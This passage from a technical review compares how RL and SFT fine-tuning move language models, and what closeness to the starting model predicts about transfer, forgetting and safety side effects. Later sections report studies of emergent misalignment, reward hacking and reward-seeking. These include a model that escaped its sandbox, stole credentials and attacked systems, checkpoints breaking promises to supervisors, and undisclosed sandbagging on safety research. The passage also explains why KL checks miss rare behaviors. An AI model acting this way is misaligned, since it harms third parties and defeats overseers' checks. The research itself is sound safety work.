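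The paper explains this with a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL with a very weak KL penalty promotes every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps their relative frequencies. SFT promotes only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. Suppose that on a new task the starting model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that RL training has promoted A and B. The RL-trained model then uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, with a tuned-to-base KL of 0.22. Success rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works on the new task and falls from 20% to zero if only C works, although the KL is the same in both cases. SFT on a teacher who demonstrated only B would move the model further, to a KL of 1.20, and raise success to 100% if only B works.

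In this theory, transfer depends on whether the strategies that training promotes suit the new task. Staying close to the starting model preserves its preferences, which can be right or wrong. The theory assumes that each strategy is a single choice from a fixed list, so it shows that distance needn't determine transfer, but not how often distance fails to predict transfer in practice.

### Distance and generalization in the same experiment

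Most of the evidence above consists of test scores, without measurements of distance. Three studies allow some comparison of the two:

| Study | Distance | Generalization | Were data and settings matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | KL, token ranks, representations | Other subjects after mathematics | No, learning rates differed fifty-fold |
| Lin, Sang and colleagues | Strength of a penalty | New rules and harder puzzles | Yes, but only within SFT |
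| Piskorz and colleagues | Share of unchanged weights | Harder Countdown puzzles | Yes, but for distillation instead of RL |

In the distillation study, students trained on their own text did better on harder puzzles even though their updates were no sparser. This is weak evidence against closeness in weights as the cause of better generalization.

The penalty experiment is closer to a causal test. Lin, Sang and colleagues ran SFT on bare answers with the same data and learning rate, and added a penalty on either the squared change in the weights or tuned-to-base KL. The table shows the results for Llama with the weight penalty. The columns for renamed moves and new card values average several versions of the test.

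| Penalty strength | Sokoban, training rule | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid | Cards, training rule | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% | 38% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 3% | 50% | 34% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 44% | 38% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 59% | 30% | 15% | 8% |

Keeping the model close to its starting point made it follow new rules, probably because Llama could already read instructions before training and the penalty preserved that ability. A test with a changed rule requires both an old ability (reading the rule) and a new one (solving the puzzle). Staying close can therefore raise the score without improving the new skill.

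The larger grid, which keeps the old rule, is a cleaner test of the new skill. On that grid, a mild penalty helped Llama and a strong one hurt it, while every strength of the weight penalty lowered Qwen's score. Varied prompts worked far better than any penalty, bringing Llama to 88% on renamed moves while keeping it at 91% under the training rule. The KL penalty results are harder to use because two rows are identical for Llama and Qwen, presumably through a copying error.

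None of these experiments compares SFT and RL models that have equal accuracy on the training task and equal distance from the starting model. On present evidence, staying close to the starting model plausibly explains why RL models keep following instructions, but it is a poor explanation for how well they apply what they learn in training.

### When closeness gets in the way of learning

The card game also shows that staying close to the starting model can hurt performance. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5, Llama's success under the training rule dropped from 71% to 10%, and it won at most 5% of games under any new rule. Neither model earned much reward in these games before fine-tuning, and Lin, Sang and colleagues had to give both ten steps of SFT before starting RL. A model that rarely wins has to change a lot to win often, and the penalty discourages large changes.

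A single token illustrates the effect. Let p be the probability that the starting model gives the required token, and q its probability after SFT with a KL penalty of strength α. Training settles where

ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(p/(1−p)) = 1/(αq)

With α = 0.5, a token that starts at 50% reaches 90%, but one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 32%. An answer that needs two such rare tokens would be correct only about 10% of the time. With α = 0.05, tokens from either starting point get above 99.9%, which fits the experiment, where the weaker KL penalty lowered success only to 66%.

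RL has a similar difficulty even without a penalty, because it can't learn from correct answers it never samples. The model started at 0% on the image puzzle described earlier, which may be why GRPO needed 27,360 steps to learn it.

A low starting score doesn't always prevent improvement. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested Qwen on BoxNet, a task on which the starting model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts. After RL on mathematics alone, it succeeded in 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On 240 questions from other tests, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. The starting model may already have used some of these approaches, but only rarely. An approach with a 2% probability would be missing from 16 samples 72% of the time, so RL could have made an existing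 approach more common rather than produced a new one.

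## What closeness says about side effects of training

Developers can't test for every bad behavior that a training run might cause. A model trained on mathematics might become more willing to help with a crime or to misreport its own work, and nobody may think to check. If someone has already tested the starting model, how much of that testing still applies after RL depends on the kind of closeness. Lazy training would let evaluators calculate side effects in advance, while a small KL divergence only limits them, and only on the prompts where someone measured it.

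### Calculating a side effect from the starting model

Let b(θ) be a number that measures a behavior, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a particular request. If training is lazy, then

b(θ) − b(θ0) ≈ ∇b(θ0) · (θ − θ0)

An evaluator who already has the new weights could simply test the new model, so the formula is most useful before training. For plain gradient steps of size η on answers y_i with advantages A_i, it becomes

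b(θ) − b(θ0) ≈ η · Σ A_i · ∇b(θ0) · ∇log π0(y_i|x_i)

Each term in the sum is the effect of one training answer on the behavior, so a developer could find the answers that do the most harm and remove them. Making the forecast also requires predicting which answers the model will sample as it changes.

The accuracy of the prediction also depends on the scale used to measure the behavior. Suppose a behavior starts at a probability of 1% and training raises its log-odds by 9.2, exactly as the starting gradient predicts. Its probability is then 99%. Applying the formula to the probability itself would have predicted only 10%, because a probability near zero hardly changes with small changes in the weights.

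The formula also requires someone to name the behavior beforehand, and it fails if the gradients change during the run. It is still unknown whether they change in RL. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also reports nearly straight weight paths, but these don't settle the question.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

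A behavior can also be a set of possible answers to a prompt, for example all those that contain a lie. Let P0 be the probability that the starting model gives an answer in the set, and P the probability that the fine-tuned model does. Pinsker's inequality, which has the same form as the earlier bound on lost reward, states that

|P − P0| ≤ √(KL/2)

for either direction of KL, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At a KL of 0.02, no behavior on that prompt can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely, and from 2 nats upward the inequality rules out nothing.

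Many RL runs exceed that threshold. Chen and colleagues report base-to-tuned KL for six GRPO runs, with values from 0.4 to 70.6, and only two are below 2. For those two, the inequality limits the average change in a behavior to 45 and 87 points, which still allows large side effects.

For behaviors that start out rare, an exact calculation gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. With a tuned-to-base KL of 0.02, a behavior with a probability of 1% can rise to 3.6% at most, while Pinsker's inequality would allow 11%. But a KL of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, is enough to make the same behavior certain, and a behavior that starts out a hundred times rarer needs only another 4.6. A model that works as an agent may write thousands of tokens in one task, and over 5,000 tokens even an average KL of 0.001 per token adds up to 5 nats, which is more than the 4.6 needed to make the 1% behavior certain.

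Averages over prompts can mislead in the same way. If the KL is 2 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others, the average is only 0.02, but the model's behavior on that one prompt may have changed greatly.

The inequality applies only to the prompts on which KL was measured. Suppose a model changes only when it appears to have access to a company's servers, and that this is true of one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 100 prompts, the number Chen and colleagues used per task, would include no such prompts 99% of the time. The measured KL would then be zero, however badly the model behaved with real access.

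### Safety tests in the forgetting studies

Some studies of forgetting also test safety behavior. WildJailbreak measures whether a model resists prompts that try to trick it into harmful answers, and WildGuardTest measures whether it refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included both because fine-tuning often erodes safety behavior, but reported only an average over these and three other tasks. Safety could therefore have worsened under GRPO even though its average losses were mostly near zero.

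Joshi and colleagues also give only averages for GRPO, but they list every test separately for SFT and self-distillation (SDFT), which trains a model on its own text with help from a demonstration. The table shows the change from the starting Qwen2.5 model in percentage points, for the settings with the best combined score for learning and retention. Each cell gives the SFT result first, then SDFT.

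| Model and new task | Average of nine older abilities | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | −1.4 / −3.2 | −3.6 / −8.1 | −2.1 / −4.3 |
| 7B, tool use | −2.8 / −2.1 | −3.9 / −5.8 | −3.5 / −2.9 |
| 7B, bar exam | −9.9 / −5.4 | −10.9 / −9.8 | −12.0 / −6.3 |
| 14B, chemistry | −1.3 / −3.1 | −7.9 / −13.8 | −2.0 / −4.3 |
| 14B, tool use | −1.6 / −2.0 | −6.2 / −9.6 | −1.7 / −2.2 |
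| 14B, bar exam | −5.3 / −3.0 | −17.7 / −16.1 | −6.4 / −5.0 |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all twelve cases, and always by more than the average score. After SFT on chemistry, the 14B model's WildJailbreak score dropped by about a quarter, from 32.8% to 24.9%. Its average score fell by only 1.3 points, partly because coding rose by 8 points, so the average alone would suggest very mild forgetting.

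Training on the model's own text didn't reliably protect safety. On WildJailbreak, SDFT did worse than SFT in four of the six pairs. The 7B chemistry runs are the fairest comparison because both used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. In that pair, SDFT's score fell more than twice as much as SFT's, though SDFT also learned slightly more chemistry, which may account for some of the difference. SDFT has no reward, so these results don't show that RL would erode safety in the same way. But they make it risky to infer from a good average, or from on-policy sampling, that a model still refuses what it used to.

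### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

A model can also pick up bad behavior that its training data never showed. When training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In the first known case, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after SFT on insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with SFT on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They then tried RL on o3-mini, a reasoning model, using graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice. Misalignment grew as training continued. The models also became less coherent, so they evaluated the latest checkpoint that still wrote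 mostly sensible answers.

Earlier safety training made more difference in the RL experiments than in the SFT experiments. The researchers tested versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Under SFT, GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree with or without this safety training. Under RL, o3-mini became substantially more misaligned without it. The researchers suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more for on-policy methods. This fits the account in which RL reweights answers the model already gives, since the grader has few harmful answers to reward if the model rarely gives them. But the SFT and RL experiments used different models, so they can't show which method causes more misalignment for a given amount of training.

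The same study gives a reason why staying close to the starting model might not prevent the effect. The researchers searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features that became stronger after SFT on bad answers, and found one that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona from the starting model before any misaligned version exists, and compares it with random subspaces of the same size to check that the effect is specific. If the starting model already contains such a persona, training only needs to make it more active, which may take only a small change to the weights. The change can also be easy to reverse, since 200 harmless examples were enough in the OpenAI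 study to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

Those graders rewarded bad answers on purpose. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a large Anthropic model on 80 environments that came from the company's real training and were known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack in these tests.

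Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers write that ordinary behavioral tests would hardly have revealed the problem. A KL divergence measured on everyday prompts could easily miss it too, because the worst behavior appeared in situations where a score was at stake. The study found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaged research. It had no SFT run for comparison, so it is evidence about faulty rewards more than about how RL differs from SFT.

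### Reward-seeking over a training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a more general tendency than reward hacking, which occurs on particular tasks. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. This is hard to detect, because such a model gives the same answers as a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Two models could therefore have a KL divergence of zero on every training prompt and still act differently when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

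The researchers created a conflict by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to succeed.

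The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint's rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

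A test with harmless preferences gave a similar result. The documents described which of two coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader favored, and which one users, OpenAI's leadership or European law favored. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer agentic ones. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

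The tendency may depend on the run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Shiromani reported that RL moved the weights of the 7B versions of Olmo 3 by only about a thousandth of their total norm. It's unclear whether this explains the difference, because OpenAI hasn't published how far o3's weights moved, and the two runs also differed in model, tasks and amount of training.

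Beliefs about the grader affected models' choices more after the models had learned to hack rewards. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, these beliefs shifted the choice between two coding styles by an average of 33 points before RL on hackable tasks and 86 points after. With Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. Separately, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this gap had grown during RL.

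### How a trait spreads

A behavior doesn't have to earn reward directly to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. Suppose that a round of training scales the probability of each answer in proportion to a weight w, and let t be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for the others. The trait's share of the answers then changes by

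Cov(w, t) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance. Take a trait that appears in 10% of answers, and suppose that answers with the trait succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. If w is the success rate, the covariance is 0.009 and the average weight is 0.51, so the trait gains 1.8 percentage points in the first round. Each round multiplies its odds by 1.2. If the success rates stay the same, the trait appears in 96% of answers after 30 rounds. The first round has a KL of less than 0.002, while the whole run has one of about 2.1, so limiting each step doesn't prevent a large change overall.

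The paper used GRPO to train a simple policy, a table of probabilities with no shared weights. Traits positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common, closely matching the equation. A trait that no answer displayed at the start could not appear later. This is the most reassuring consequence of on-policy sampling, but it depends on the policy having no shared weights. A neural network does share weights across answers, so training on one answer can raise the probability of others that the model has never sampled.

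A low starting probability isn't much protection either. In the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out arbitrarily rare and still dominate after training if the training tasks are varied enough, because attention to the grader increases reward in every environment, while a trick that works in one environment increases it only there. Developers also use varied training to make models broadly capable, so avoiding it would make models less capable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments against data.

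### What evaluators could learn from distance

The main results of the OpenAI persona study, the o3 study and the Anthropic study of hackable environments don't include KL from the starting model or the size of the weight change. They therefore don't show how far a model moves before such side effects appear, or whether SFT would have to move it further to produce them.

Measuring the distance would still be useful as a warning signal. Most safety tests check for a behavior that somebody has already thought of, but KL responds to any change in the answers. An evaluator could run the fine-tuned model on simulated tasks and compute log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) for each answer. A person or another model could then start by reading the answers with the highest values, which are the ones whose probability fine-tuning raised by the largest factor. Many would reflect harmless changes in style, but a sharp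 rise in KL between two checkpoints would at least show the developer when to look more closely.

The direction of KL matters here because tuned-to-base KL is the one that penalizes new answers. Suppose the probability of a behavior rises from one in a million to 20% on some prompt. Tuned-to-base KL is then at least 2.3, but base-to-tuned KL, the measure used in the proposed forgetting law, can be as low as 0.22.

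Weight change is a cruder signal because it doesn't show which behaviors changed. In the runs by Joshi and colleagues, it didn't even reveal catastrophic forgetting, a much larger effect than a rare act of deception.

A low tuned-to-base KL is harder to interpret than a high one, especially if the reward is faulty. Suppose a base model solves a programming task honestly 5% of the time, cheats by tampering with the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. A correct reward accepts only the honest solutions. By the earlier lemma on filtering, the closest model that always earns this reward has a KL of −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A faulty reward also accepts the cheating. The closest model that always earns it cheats one time in six, yet it is closer to the base model, with a KL of −ln 0.06, or 2.81.

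If no honest solution can pass, the closest successful model cheats every time, which puts it 4.6 nats from the starting model, as given earlier. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 programming problems of this kind. Their tests were deliberately wrong, so a program could pass only by exploiting them, for example by exiting before they ran. The paper found that training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior didn't prevent the hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

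A KL penalty helps little here. By the earlier formula, training with a penalty of strength β can multiply the odds of a rewarded answer over an unrewarded one by exp(1/β). At β = 0.04, the strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, that factor is about 72 billion. Even a cheat that the starting model produces once in a million answers would become nearly certain if nothing else earned the reward. In practice the model might never sample such a rare cheat, but that becomes less likely as developers train for longer and on more tasks. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

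*Shallow Beliefs* also trained models in a version of the same environment with the loopholes closed, which would help separate the effect of distance from that of reward quality. If both kinds of model had the same KL from the starting model on ordinary prompts, but only those from the faulty environment misbehaved elsewhere, that KL could not distinguish them. Adding SFT models trained on the cheating answers, and matched to the RL models in how often they cheat, would show whether RL's closeness to the starting model limits misbehavior elsewhere when the reward is faulty.
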